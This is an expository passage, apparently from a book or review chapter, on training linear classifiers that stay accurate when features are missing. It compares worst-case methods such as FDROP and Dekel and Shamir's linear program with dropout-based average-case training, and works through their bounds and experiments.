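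3. Find new weights that minimise the L2 penalty plus C times the highest of the linear functions drawn so far (or zero, if that is higher). This is a small quadratic program with roughly one constraint per round.
4. Compare the minimum from step 3 with the true objective at the current weights. The first can't exceed the best achievable value and the second can't be below it, so the algorithm stops once the gap is small enough.

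Memory and time per round grow in proportion to n·d, and the chapter reports convergence within a few hundred rounds. *Bundle Methods for Regularized Risk Minimization* (Teo, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2010) proves that the number of rounds needed to reach precision epsilon grows no faster than 1/epsilon. Teo and colleagues also give an online version that takes one example at a time, finds its worst mask and immediately adjusts the weights.

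The same method works for other kinds of changes to an input, provided the worst one can be found quickly. Teo and colleagues use it for a broader set of changes, which they call FSCALE, where the adversary multiplies up to K word counts by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives deletion of at most K features, because their algorithm leaves a feature alone if deleting it would raise the margin. Finding the worst change takes time proportional to d·log d, as sorting does.

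### The dual weight vector and kernels

FDROP as a whole also has a dual, which gives a formula for the best weights. In an ordinary support vector machine, w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, where input i has weight y_i·α_i and α_i lies between 0 and C. For FDROP the formula is

w_j = sum over i of α_i · y_i · x_ij · (1 - λ_ij).

The λ_ij lie between 0 and 1 and sum to K for each example, so the best weights are a combination of training examples from which the adversary has deleted K features' worth of input.

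Globerson and Roweis point out that λ_ij can be fractional, so no feature has to be deleted entirely. A training set with one example, x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = +1, shows why. A support vector machine gives each feature a weight of 0.25, just enough for a margin of 1. With K = 2, FDROP requires a margin of 1 from whichever two features remain, so it doubles the weights to 0.5 (as long as C is at least 1). With these weights, all six masks are equally harmful, and the dual splits the deletion evenly, with every λ equal to 1/2 and α equal to 1. If λ deleted features 1 and 2 completely, the formula would put all the weight on features 3 and 4, and the adversary would switch to deleting those.

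The formula also shows why kernels are a problem. A kernel gives the dot product of two nonlinearly transformed inputs without carrying out the transformation, which lets a support vector machine learn curved boundaries. This works because the ordinary dual uses the training inputs only through their dot products. FDROP's dual uses dot products between partly deleted inputs, and the deletions are among the unknowns, so the solver can't compute the kernel values in advance. According to the *Dataset Shift* chapter, solving for the weights and masks together would typically be a non-convex problem with a nonlinear kernel. Sorting also fails because the score no longer splits into one contribution per feature.

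Kernels can still be used in some cases. Teo and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss stays convex in the learned function even with a nonlinear kernel, so the main difficulty is finding the worst change. If there are few possible changes, the algorithm can try them all. Teo and colleagues did this for MNIST digits with a nonlinear kernel and 20 changes, such as small shifts, rotations and shears, and the resulting classifier was more accurate than one trained without them. The same approach should work for a group budget that allows only a handful of masks.

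### One mask shared by all examples

When all examples share one mask, as with a dead camera pixel, the total worst-case loss is still convex in the weights, because the loss under each mask is a sum of convex functions and the maximum of convex functions is convex. But sorting each example's contributions no longer finds the worst mask.

Allowing fractional masks doesn't solve this. The adversary maximises a linear function on each example when the masks are separate, but a sum of hinge losses, each with a bend at margin 1, when the mask is shared. This sum is convex, and maximising a convex function is generally hard because it can have many local peaks. Globerson and Roweis found no efficient method but did not prove that the problem is hard.

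Computing the maximum loss under a shared mask, which deletes the same K features from every example, is NP-hard. To see this, take a group of people and create one feature per person, each with weight 1. For every pair of friends, add a positive example with a 1 for each of the two friends and a 0 for everyone else. Every margin is 2. Deleting one friend's feature leaves a margin of 1 and no hinge loss, while deleting both leaves a margin of 0 and a loss of 1. The total loss is therefore the number of friendships among the K people whose features are deleted. It reaches K(K - 1)/2 exactly when those K people are all friends with one another. Computing the maximum loss would therefore reveal whether the group contains K mutual friends, which is the NP-hard clique problem. The same construction works for the number of mistakes, if a margin of zero counts as a mistake.

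*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar result for an attacker who must fool many linear classifiers with one perturbation of limited Euclidean length. That problem is NP-complete in general, but solvable in polynomial time if the number of classifiers is fixed. Likewise, the worst shared mask can be found in polynomial time if the number of examples is fixed. A sum of hinge losses equals the largest total of (1 - margin) over any subset of the examples, and for a given subset, the worst shared mask deletes the K features with the largest summed contributions. Checking every subset therefore takes one sort per subset, which is 1,024 sorts for ten examples but far too many for a thousand.

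Globerson and Roweis also compare FDROP with feature selection, which looks for a few features that predict well by themselves. Feature selection minimises the loss over both the weights and the choice of features, and a minimum of convex functions is usually not convex. The problem is therefore hard even if each example may use its own set of features, although sorting finds the best set for any fixed weights. They suggest selecting the features that FDROP's adversary deletes most often. In their first trials, this worked about as well as information gain, a standard selection score.

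### Experiments

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear support vector machine on artificial data, handwritten digits and two collections of email. In the artificial test described earlier, they set C by cross-validation, and the error rates all fell between roughly 20% and 30%. They also found that the adversary deleted the first feature from every training example in which that feature was 1 and the label was positive, as one would expect for the feature with the largest weight.

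The digit experiments used 12 pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5, on which a support vector machine made more than 5% errors. The classifiers were trained on 50 complete images of each digit, tuned on 200 further images and tested on 300, and the whole procedure was repeated on 20 random subsets of the data. The test images lost between 0 and 150 of their 784 pixels, in steps of 25. As more pixels were removed, FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. Images of digits without their 50 most useful pixels illustrate what the adversary does. An eight looks very much like a five, and a nine like a seven.

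The two spam tests used only 50 training emails each. On SpamBase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails, FDROP had a lower error rate than the support vector machine even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis think either the emails changed over time or the support vector machine overfitted the small training set. If overfitting was the cause, the gain on complete emails may come from stronger regularisation and have little to do with missing words.

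The digit and spam experiments don't test the worst-case guarantee, because they deleted features at random, which is much milder than worst-case deletion. Deleting 150 of 784 pixels at random leaves, on average, 81% of the pixels' contribution to the margin. In the four-feature example, the concentrated classifier's hinge loss averages 0.5 over the six masks, but its worst is 1.2.

The tuning images had gone through the same deletions as the test images, and Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each pair of digits and each deletion level. The comparison was fair because both methods got the same tuning data, but tuning K mostly matches FDROP's level of protection to a known amount of random damage. The best K averaged only about 10 to 20, even though up to 150 pixels were missing, and a classifier trained with K = 20 has no guarantee against 150 deletions. Training for random deletion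 may give better average performance under random deletion, as *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) and *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) both found in comparisons with FDROP.

A direct test would delete the K features with the largest contributions from each labelled test example and count how often the prediction is wrong. This would take little computation, but Globerson and Roweis do not report such a figure. The artificial test comes closest because it always deletes the most heavily weighted feature, but deleting that feature does no harm in examples where it hurts the prediction.

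A larger spam test, in which nobody deleted any features, gives better evidence that FDROP is useful in practice. The data came from a 2006 competition, with 4,000 training emails from one source and 7,500 test emails from three other inboxes. The vocabulary had 206,908 words, so the quadratic program would have had more than 800 million variables, and the researchers used the bundle method instead. They tuned C and K on a separate dataset, which gave K = 14. The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports an accuracy of 86.6% for FDROP and 77.2% for the support vector machine. This is a large improvement under a natural change in the data, but it comes from only one dataset, and words can change between inboxes in many ways besides disappearing.

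Teo and colleagues used the same data with different preprocessing and reported 81.7% for FDROP and 74.8% for the ordinary hinge loss. Their FSCALE method reached 83.7% with settings that let the adversary multiply up to ten word counts by factors between one half and eight. According to the chapter, the adversary can also be too strong. When no features go missing, or when the training set is large, K = 0 may give the most accurate classifier, and it should then also perform best on the tuning data.

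## Features of unequal importance

FDROP's budget counts every deleted feature equally, so a corner pixel counts as much as one in the middle of a digit. The journal version of Dekel and Shamir's paper uses the total-importance budget instead, which gives each feature j an importance v_j and limits the total importance of the deleted features to N. It also replaces the fixed target margin of 1 with one that depends on how much is missing, and the L2 penalty with a limit on the size of each weight.

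The designer has to choose the importances. Dekel and Shamir interpret v_j as how informative a feature is, and their conference paper suggests that it could also represent the cost of collecting a feature, such as a test result. But in the budget, a larger v_j makes a feature harder to lose, so setting v_j by informativeness assumes that the most informative features are also the most dependable. Dekel and Shamir defend this assumption for images by noting that a designer could put more fault-tolerant sensors on the important pixels. It looks like a poor assumption for the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, where recent vital signs and pending laboratory values were among the inputs that increasingly went missing.

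### A margin that grows with what is left

Let V be the total importance of all the features and N the most importance the adversary can delete, so that at least P = V - N remains. If the surviving features have total importance R, the target margin is R/P. This equals 1 when the adversary deletes the full N and V/P when nothing is missing. With four features of importance 1 and N = 2, the target is 2 for a complete input, 1.5 with one feature missing and 1 with two missing.

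The loss on an example is the largest shortfall from the target over all allowed masks, or zero if every target is met. The concentrated classifier from the earlier example has contributions of 3, 0.2, 0.2 and -0.4. Deleting the first feature leaves a margin of 0, which is 1.5 short of the target of 1.5. Deleting the first two leaves a margin of -0.2, which is only 1.2 short because the target is lower, at 1. The loss is therefore 1.5, and the worst mask doesn't use the whole budget. The spread classifier has margins of 2.8, 2.1 and 1.4 after zero, one and two deletions, which meet every target, so its loss is zero.

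Dekel and Shamir acknowledge that a real adversary would always do as much damage as possible, but they raise the target for milder deletions so that the classifier becomes more confident when it has more information. This is reasonable if the features are redundant and each adds some evidence, and they regard redundancy as a precondition for the whole approach. The target never falls below 1, so the average loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case error rate on the training data.

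The training problem is to minimise the average of the losses ξ_i subject to

- y_i·(b + sum of w_j·x_ij over the surviving features) ≥ R/P - ξ_i, for every example i and every allowed mask
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example
- |w_j| ≤ C for every feature.

This is a linear program, but it has a constraint for every combination of example and mask, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of features.

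### A program of manageable size

With the weights fixed, deleting feature j removes its contribution c_j from the margin but also lowers the target by v_j/P. The adversary therefore gains c_j - v_j/P and uses v_j of the budget. Choosing which features to delete is the knapsack problem, in which items of different values and sizes must be chosen to fit a limited capacity. Sorting solves it when all the importances are equal, but with unequal importances it is NP-hard in general.

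Dekel and Shamir let the adversary delete fractions of features, as Globerson and Roweis do for FDROP. The best fractional strategy takes the features in order of contribution per unit of importance, deletes each one completely until the next doesn't fit, and spends the rest of the budget on part of that one. At most one feature per example ends up partly deleted. Linear programming duality then turns the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation, and the training problem becomes

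minimise the average of the ξ_i

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξ_i ≥ (sum over j of α_ij) - P·λ_i - y_i·b
- α_ij ≥ (λ_i + 1/P)·v_j - y_i·w_j·x_ij
- α_ij, λ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0
- |w_j| ≤ C.

The threshold λ_i + 1/P is a rate of contribution per unit of importance, and α_ij is the amount by which feature j falls short of that rate. For m examples and n features, the problem has O(mn) variables and constraints, but a general-purpose solver is still slow on it. The examples are linked only through the shared weights and bias, and Dekel and Shamir use this structure to write a solver whose running time in practice grows with m·n² and whose memory use grows with m·n.

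Their Theorem 1 relates the small program to the exponential one:

- The optimum of the small program is never below that of the exponential one, and its weights satisfy all the exponential program's constraints. The average loss it reports is therefore a valid upper bound.
- If every v_j is 0 or 1, the two programs have the same optimum. The lemma behind this also needs N to be a whole number, because a fractional adversary with N = 2.5 could delete half a feature more than a real one.
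- For other importances, the two optima differ by at most C, provided that no feature value exceeds 1 in size.

The gap of C comes from the one feature that the fractional adversary partly deletes. That feature contributes at most C, so restoring it changes the loss on that example by at most C.

Suppose the concentrated classifier's features have importances (4, 1, 1, 1) and N = 3. A real adversary can't delete the first feature because its importance exceeds N, and the classifier meets the target under every allowed mask, so its true loss is 0. The fractional adversary deletes three quarters of the first feature, which leaves a margin of 0.75 against a target of 1, so the small program gives a loss of 0.25. Setting v_j above N, as described earlier, therefore doesn't fully protect an input that the system always has. It is safer to treat such an input like the bias and leave it out of the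 deletable features.

A large gap doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the small program never underestimates the loss. But it may pick a worse classifier than the exponential program would, and report a loss too high to be informative. A loss of 1 corresponds to a margin of zero when the adversary uses the whole budget. If C is 1 or more, Theorem 1 doesn't rule out an average loss of 1 from the small program even when some classifier has a loss of 0.

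There is also a limit to how small C can be. Without a bias, and with feature values of at most 1, a margin of 1 requires at least 1/C surviving features. If a hundred useful pixels always survive, C can be 0.01 and the gap is negligible. If only five laboratory results survive, C must be at least 0.2, and a gap of 0.2 may be as large as the loss.

### Why the weights have a cap

When feature values lie between -1 and 1, capping every weight at C means that no single deletion can take more than C off the margin. An L1 or L2 penalty limits the weights only in total, so one weight can use up most of the allowance. For example, suppose a positive example has features (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the classifier must give it a margin of 1. The cheapest weights depend on the penalty:

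| Quantity to minimise | Weights | Margin without feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Largest absolute weight (L∞) | 1/3 for every feature | 0.67 |

The L1 solution is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero. If a classifier has s non-zero weights and those s features are missing, its output depends only on its bias, however many other features are still available. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, suggest that algorithms that try to use as few features as possible are more vulnerable because they may learn not to use the redundant features that would have protected them.

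Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, derive the same penalty using dual norms. If an attacker can change the features by at most rho in total, the margin can fall by at most rho times the largest absolute weight. When feature values lie between -1 and 1, deleting any K features changes them by at most K in total, so setting rho = K covers every such deletion. They trained support vector machines with five different penalties to detect spam and malicious PDF files, then let an attacker change a growing number of features. The classifier with the L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly. This is only indirect evidence about deletion, since the spammer could add words as well as remove them and the PDF attacker could only add keywords.

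A mixture of the L1 and L∞ penalties was also tested for devices that can compute only a few features. It reduced robustness somewhat but set many weights to zero.

Sparse weights can help against other kinds of change. When every feature can shift slightly, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, as described earlier, so an L1 penalty is the natural protection. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proves a link between sparsity and this kind of robustness for linear classifiers, but the link doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that compressing the inputs with sparse principal component analysis makes classifiers more robust to small perturbations than the standard version does. The designer therefore needs to know whether a few features will be missing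 or many will shift slightly, because the two cases call for opposite penalties.

### Bounding the error on new examples

A low worst-case loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low error rate in use. Dekel and Shamir bound the error on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, after the adversary has deleted features from them. Standard theory still applies despite the deletions at deployment because the loss already accounts for them.

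Let L be the share of training examples for which some allowed mask leaves a margin below κ·R/P. With κ = 0.5, for instance, an example counts towards L if its margin can fall below half the target. The bound assumes that there is no bias, that every importance is positive and that feature values lie between -1 and 1. With probability at least 1 - δ over the choice of training set, every classifier whose weights lie between -C and C has a worst-case error rate of at most

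L + sqrt(2·L·β/(m - 1)) + 2β/(m - 1),

where β = ln(m/δ) + sum over j of ln(max(4PC/(κ·v_j), 1)).

SpamBase has 57 features, and half of its emails make a training set of about 2,300. Take v_j = 1 and N = 10, so that P = 47, with C = 0.1, κ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and L = 0.1. Then:

- 4PC/κ = 37.6, and its logarithm is about 3.63
- the 57 features together add 206.7 to β
- ln(m/δ) = ln(46,000) adds 10.7, so β is about 217.5
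- β/(m - 1) is about 0.0946
- the bound is 0.1 + 0.138 + 0.189, or about 0.43.

The last term, 2β/(m - 1), is the largest, and 95% of β comes from the number of features. If 40% of the emails are spam, labelling every email legitimate gives an error rate of 40%, which is lower than the bound. With ten times as many training examples and all else equal, the bound falls to about 0.16.

The bound is loose partly because it comes from the simple formula. The full theorem's bound is the highest true error rate compatible with L, where compatibility is judged by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On the same numbers, this bound is about 0.28.

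Each feature adds a term because of how the proof applies McAllester's PAC-Bayesian theorem, a result about classifiers drawn at random from a region. The proof constructs a box around the learned weights, in which weight j can move by κ·v_j/(2P) either way without using up more than half of the spare margin. It then compares the volume of this box with that of the cube of all allowed weights. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per feature, each at most ln(max(4PC/(κ·v_j), 1)). Dekel and Shamir take this as theoretical support for the weight cap, since the cap makes the set of allowed weights a cube.

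This dependence makes the bound least useful for images. In the USPS collection of handwritten digits, a pair of digits has about 1,860 images on average, each with 256 pixels. With P = 200 and the same C and κ as before, the last term alone is about 1.4, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, later proved a bound for an adversary who can change any k features to any values. Their classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. The bound holds for any data distribution, but its main term also grows with the number of features. For 57 features, k = 10 and 2,300 examples, that term is about 0.99 times an unspecified constant, and another term adds 0.33 at δ = 0.05.

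Held-out data gives a much tighter bound. Mesterharm and colleagues split the features into groups, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. If the groups don't overlap, a corrupted feature can change only one vote, which reduces the correct label's lead by at most two. With 25 voters on an italic letter recognition task, the error on 5,248 uncorrupted test examples was about 6%. Counting the examples with a narrow lead showed that corrupting any five features could raise this error to at most 10%. To allow for sampling error, their theorem adds a term that depends on the number of held-out examples and the confidence level but not on the number of features.

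The same approach works for a linear classifier with equal importances. Sorting each held-out example's feature contributions shows whether any allowed mask makes the prediction wrong. If 10% of 2,300 held-out examples fail this test, the worst-case error rate on new data is at most 12.6% with 95% confidence. However, those examples can't be used for training, and the result covers only the classifier that was tested. Dekel and Shamir's bound holds for all allowed weights at once, which is partly why it is so loose.

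### The Perceptron version

Keeping the whole linear program in memory is expensive, and solving it for MNIST took a server with 16 GB. Dekel and Shamir therefore offer a second algorithm based on the Perceptron, a classic method that learns from one example at a time. It starts with all the weights and the bias at zero and processes each example as follows:

1. Find the allowed mask that gives the largest loss at the current weights.
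2. If that loss is zero, move on to the next example.
3. Otherwise, add τ·y·x_j to the weight of every surviving feature and τ·y to the bias.
4. Clip every weight and the bias to the range from -C to C.

The step size is τ = C·sqrt((n + 1)/(2m)). Clipping projects the weights onto the cube of allowed weights, moving them to the nearest point in the cube. This never takes them further from any classifier inside the cube, so the usual Perceptron proof still works.

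The guarantee is a regret bound, which compares the algorithm with the best fixed classifier in hindsight. For any sequence of examples, the average loss along the way is at most the average loss of any fixed classifier in the cube plus

C·sqrt(2(n + 1)/m).

The theorem assumes that the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, but the proof of the regret bound only needs each example's Euclidean length to be at most 1. Dividing 57 features between -1 and 1 by the square root of 57, about 7.55, meets this weaker condition. Keeping the scores the same then requires raising a cap of 0.1 to 0.755. With 2,300 examples, the extra term is about 0.17.

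Dekel and Shamir average the weights from all the rounds to get a single classifier. If the examples are a random sample, this classifier's expected worst-case loss on new data exceeds that of the best classifier in the cube by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the square root of n/m. The algorithm needs very little memory because it can discard each example after using it.

### From deletion to random noise

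The same training also protects against corruption if the damaged features contain random noise. In this setting, the adversary chooses up to N features to corrupt but not their new values, which are random, have mean zero and lie between -1 and 1. Every feature has importance 1.

Each corrupted feature then adds to the score a random amount between -C and C, and these amounts partly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms can stray from its average, the probability that they take γ or more off the margin is at most ε if

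γ = C·sqrt(2N·ln(1/ε)).

The error rate under corruption is therefore at most ε plus the share of new examples for which some deletion leaves a margin below γ·R/P. With N = 10, C = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, γ is about 0.77. If N rises to 100, the noise could reduce the margin by as much as 10, but γ is only about 2.4. When features are redundant, the margin from the surviving ones grows roughly in proportion to their number, while γ grows with the square root of N. Dekel and Shamir conclude that, with enough features, the method can tolerate as much random corruption as deletion.

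Dekel and Shamir's conference paper set γ at half this size, which is too small. For a target ε of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 0.47. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the false values, or a fault that pushes many sensors in the same direction at once.

### Experiments

Dekel and Shamir begin with an artificial test of over-reliance on a few features. They generated 1,000 points with 20 ordinary features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and then added two features that were exact copies of the resulting label. When they removed one copy from the test data, a support vector machine and the linear program both still made no errors. When they removed both, the support vector machine's error rate rose to 0.477, close to guessing, while the linear program's rose to 0.22. Without the copies, the flipped labels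 make an error rate much below 0.2 impossible. The settings favored the linear program, because they gave each copy an importance of 10 and every other feature an importance of 1, and set N = 20, exactly the total importance of the two copies.

The main experiments used four public datasets and an adversary that deleted the most useful features from each test example. The baselines were a support vector machine and the faster version of FDROP by Teo and colleagues.

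| Dataset | Features | Linear program and Perceptron compared with FDROP, under deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | About the same |
| SpamBase | 57 | About the same |
| USPS digits, 45 pairs | 256 | Better |
| MNIST digits, 45 pairs | 784 | Better |

Both new methods beat the support vector machine under deletion on all four datasets. Under corruption, which replaced the chosen features with Gaussian noise, they beat it on all but the breast cancer data, where no method was clearly better. The linear program seemed more accurate under deletion, and the Perceptron did better under corruption.

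Dekel and Shamir set the importances with a heuristic. For each feature, they found the threshold that gave the most information about the label, used that amount of information as v_j, and scaled the values to average 1. This made little difference on SpamBase, where most of the words were about equally informative. On MNIST, however, equal importances let the adversary ruin every method's predictions, including those of their own method, even with a small N. The good results on MNIST therefore depend on the assumption that informative pixels are harder to lose. If any pixel can fail as easily as any other, these experiments give no reason to expect the method to withstand the worst case.

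The researchers attribute the advantage of the linear program and the Perceptron over FDROP on the digits to redundancy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. But the unequal importances of the features could also explain it. FDROP trains against an adversary limited by the number of features it removes, whereas the test limited the adversary by the total importance of those features. The linear program and the Perceptron trained with the same importances as the test. The methods tied on SpamBase, where the importances were nearly equal, and differed on the digits, where the importances were less equal. In another artificial test, any 3 of 40 features were enough to separate the classes before the researchers added noise. Despite this redundancy, the linear program and FDROP performed similarly under deletion, although the linear program did better under corruption.

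The conference paper has some evidence that the linear program has an advantage without the weighted adversary. In that paper, Dekel and Shamir repeated Globerson and Roweis's experiments with 50 training examples and random deletion, and the linear program clearly led on both spam and the digits 4 and 7. The lead on spam didn't reappear in the journal version, which used larger training sets and deleted the most useful features, so it may have depended on the small training sets or the milder deletion.

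The adversary in the main experiments was also somewhat weaker than the theory allows. It was greedy: it considered the features in order of contribution per unit of importance and deleted each helpful one that still fitted the budget. With equal importances this finds the worst mask, but with unequal ones it may not. Suppose that N = 4 and an example has these contributions:

| Feature | Importance | Contribution | Contribution per unit of importance |
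|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| B | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | -3.5 | -3.5 |

With all features present, the margin is 3.8. The greedy adversary deletes A and then has too little of its budget left to delete B or C, so the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is still correct. Deleting B and C instead would reduce the margin to -0.2 and make the prediction wrong. The measured error rates may therefore understate the worst case.

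The greedy adversary probably understates the damage only slightly for digits, because it falls short of the best possible deletion by at most the contribution of the first helpful feature that doesn't fit, and one pixel usually contributes little. The understatement could be larger with a dozen medical tests of very different importance. A fractional adversary, which can delete part of the first feature that doesn't fit, gives an upper limit on the damage. In this example the limit is 4.3, compared with 3.3 for the greedy adversary and 4.0 for the true worst case. Reporting error rates for both adversaries would show how much the approximation matters.

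## Preparing for the worst deletion or for the average one

FDROP and Dekel and Shamir's linear program both train a classifier against the most damaging deletions that the budget allows. The usual objection is that in most applications nobody is choosing the deletions. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* makes this objection, and so do Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*. The argument goes roughly like this:

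1. Features go missing because a sensor breaks, a computation runs out of time or a writer picks a synonym. These causes rarely single out the features the classifier needs most.
2. A classifier prepared for the worst mask gives up accuracy on ordinary inputs.
3. The designer should therefore minimise the average loss under random deletion.

Neither paper argues for step 2 at length, but the conclusion depends on it, because there would be no reason to avoid protecting against a rare event if doing so had no downside. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* also objects that worst-case training is slow, which was a fair criticism of the quadratic program but less so of the bundle method.

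### The average loss under random deletion

One way to prepare for random deletion is to make many copies of each training example, set random features to zero in each copy, and train on all of them. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* gets the effect of infinitely many copies by deriving a formula for the average loss. Each feature is deleted independently with probability q, and the remaining features are divided by 1 - q so that each feature keeps its average value. This kind of training is usually called dropout.

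For the squared loss the derivation is short. The average of feature j after deletion and rescaling is (1 - q)·x_j/(1 - q) = x_j, and the average of its square is x_j²/(1 - q). Its variance is therefore

x_j²/(1 - q) - x_j² = q/(1 - q) · x_j².

Because the deletions are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by w_j². The average squared distance from a target equals the squared distance of the average plus the variance, so

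average squared loss = (1 - margin)² + q/(1 - q) · (sum of w_j²·x_j²).

The best weights then come from solving one system of linear equations. The formula for those weights in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* misprints the factor q/(1 - q) as q(1 - q), which at q = 0.5 makes the penalty a quarter of its correct size. The paper's own table of variances gives the correct factor, as does *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020).

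Since y² = 1, each w_j²·x_j² is the square of a contribution. Random deletion thus penalises all the squared contributions, while FDROP subtracts the K largest contributions from the margin. For the two four-feature classifiers from earlier, the numbers are similar if q = 1/4, which deletes one feature on average:

| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for random deletion, q = 1/4 | 3.08 | 0.65 |
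| Largest contribution (K = 1) | 3 | 0.7 |
| Average hinge loss, one random feature deleted | 0.25 | 0 |
| Worst-case hinge loss, one feature deleted | 1 | 0 |

Both penalties favour the spread classifier. The two hinge losses differ for the concentrated classifier because only one of its four possible deletions does any harm.

The methods differ more when there are many small contributions. Suppose an input has 100 features, of which 60 contribute 0.1 each and 40 contribute -0.1 each, for a margin of 2. Deleting each feature with probability 25% leaves an average margin of 1.5 before rescaling, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the prediction is wrong well under 0.1% of the time. An adversary who deletes 25 helpful features lowers the margin by 2.5, to -0.5, so the prediction is always wrong. Random deletion removes harmful features as well as helpful ones, so the effects largely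 cancel.

### Other loss functions

The average of the exponential loss, exp(-margin), also has an exact formula. It is a product with one factor per feature, q + (1 - q)·exp(-c_j/(1 - q)), where c_j is the feature's contribution. The average log loss has no such formula, so *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* minimises an upper bound, the logarithm of 1 plus that product. Computing the slope of this bound takes about ten times as long as computing the slope of the ordinary log loss.

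Chen and colleagues extend the approach to the hinge loss and call the result Dropout-SVM. Call 1 minus the margin after deletion the shortfall. The hinge loss is half the sum of the shortfall and its absolute value, and the average absolute value can't exceed the root mean square, so

average hinge loss ≤ 1/2 · (average shortfall + root-mean-square shortfall).

The right-hand side depends only on the mean and variance derived above. With q = 1/4, the concentrated classifier has an average shortfall of -2 and a root-mean-square shortfall of about 2.66, which gives a bound of 0.33, compared with a true average of 0.25. For the spread classifier, the bound is 0.087 and the true average is 0.007, so the bound can be quite loose when errors are rare.

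Chen and colleagues derive their bound with a more elaborate probabilistic argument and minimise it by alternating between two steps. They weight each example by the inverse of its root-mean-square shortfall at the classifier's current weights, then solve a weighted least-squares problem under random deletion. Without deletions, the bound is exact and the method reduces to an ordinary support vector machine.

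### Does protection cost accuracy?

Step 2 of the objection is doubtful as a general claim. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, random deletion during training reduced errors on complete Amazon product reviews by up to 22%. The best values of q were around 0.8 to 0.9, far above any plausible rate of missing words, and the error rose steeply beyond 0.9. According to the researchers, few words in a review express an opinion, and heavy deletion stops the classifier from relying on the irrelevant ones.

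FDROP also improved accuracy on the 2006 spam competition data, where no features had been deleted. Both methods act as regularisers, and both do harm when set too strong. The objection holds only if worst-case training loses more accuracy than random deletion for the same protection. The Amazon experiments didn't test this because they didn't include FDROP.

### The MNIST comparisons

Both 2014 papers compared their methods with FDROP on incomplete inputs. They trained on all 60,000 complete MNIST images, then set randomly chosen pixels to zero in the 10,000 test images. For each share of deleted pixels, they chose q and the strength of the L2 penalty using a small validation set with the same share deleted.

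With half the pixels missing, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* reports improvements of 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the log loss over training with the same loss but no random deletion. The log-loss version beat FDROP at every level of deletion, while the squared and exponential versions beat it only when many pixels were missing. FDROP improved modestly on an ordinary hinge-loss classifier. The researchers conclude that it is better to prepare for the average deletion than for the worst one.

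Chen and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because Dropout-SVM and FDROP both start from the hinge loss, so different loss functions can't explain the gap in their error rates. Dropout-SVM made fewer errors than both FDROP and the standard support vector machine once more than 10% of the pixels were missing. Its lead over the other methods was largest when more than roughly 50% were missing.

I would not expect any other result from this design.

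The test deletions were random and independent, as the average-case methods assume, and their rate could be estimated from the validation set. FDROP is designed for deletions that target the most useful pixels, which these did not. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* describes how it tuned q but not how it chose FDROP's K, and a badly chosen K would exaggerate the gap. The experiments show that random-deletion training is better when deletions are random, but they don't test whether deployed systems lose features that way.

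### What random deletion leaves out

Some people do choose which features are missing. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* gives the example of American college applicants who take both the SAT and the ACT and then report only the better score. The college can't tell them apart from applicants who took one test. Suppose it wants to accept applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. The second group will hide their SAT scores. In the paper's example, the best the college can do is reject both groups, including the honest applicants who took only the ACT.

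Accidental gaps in the input needn't be random either. In the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, gaps increased more for some kinds of input than for others, so training a classifier on uniform random deletion would have prepared it for the wrong pattern of missing inputs.

Outages that remove several features together are another problem. In the earlier example of 20 features arriving in four feeds, each feature is missing 5% of the time. If the designer measures that rate and trains with independent deletions at q = 0.05, all five features of a given feed disappear together about 3 times in 10 million during training, compared with 5% of the time in deployment.

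Average-case training can allow for this if the designer knows about the feeds. For the squared loss, deleting whole feeds changes the penalty to q/(1 - q) times the sum of the squares of each feed's total contribution. Five features that each contribute 0.2 add 0.2 to that sum if they fail separately and 1 if they fail together. Developers of neural networks do something similar when they delete whole input types during training.

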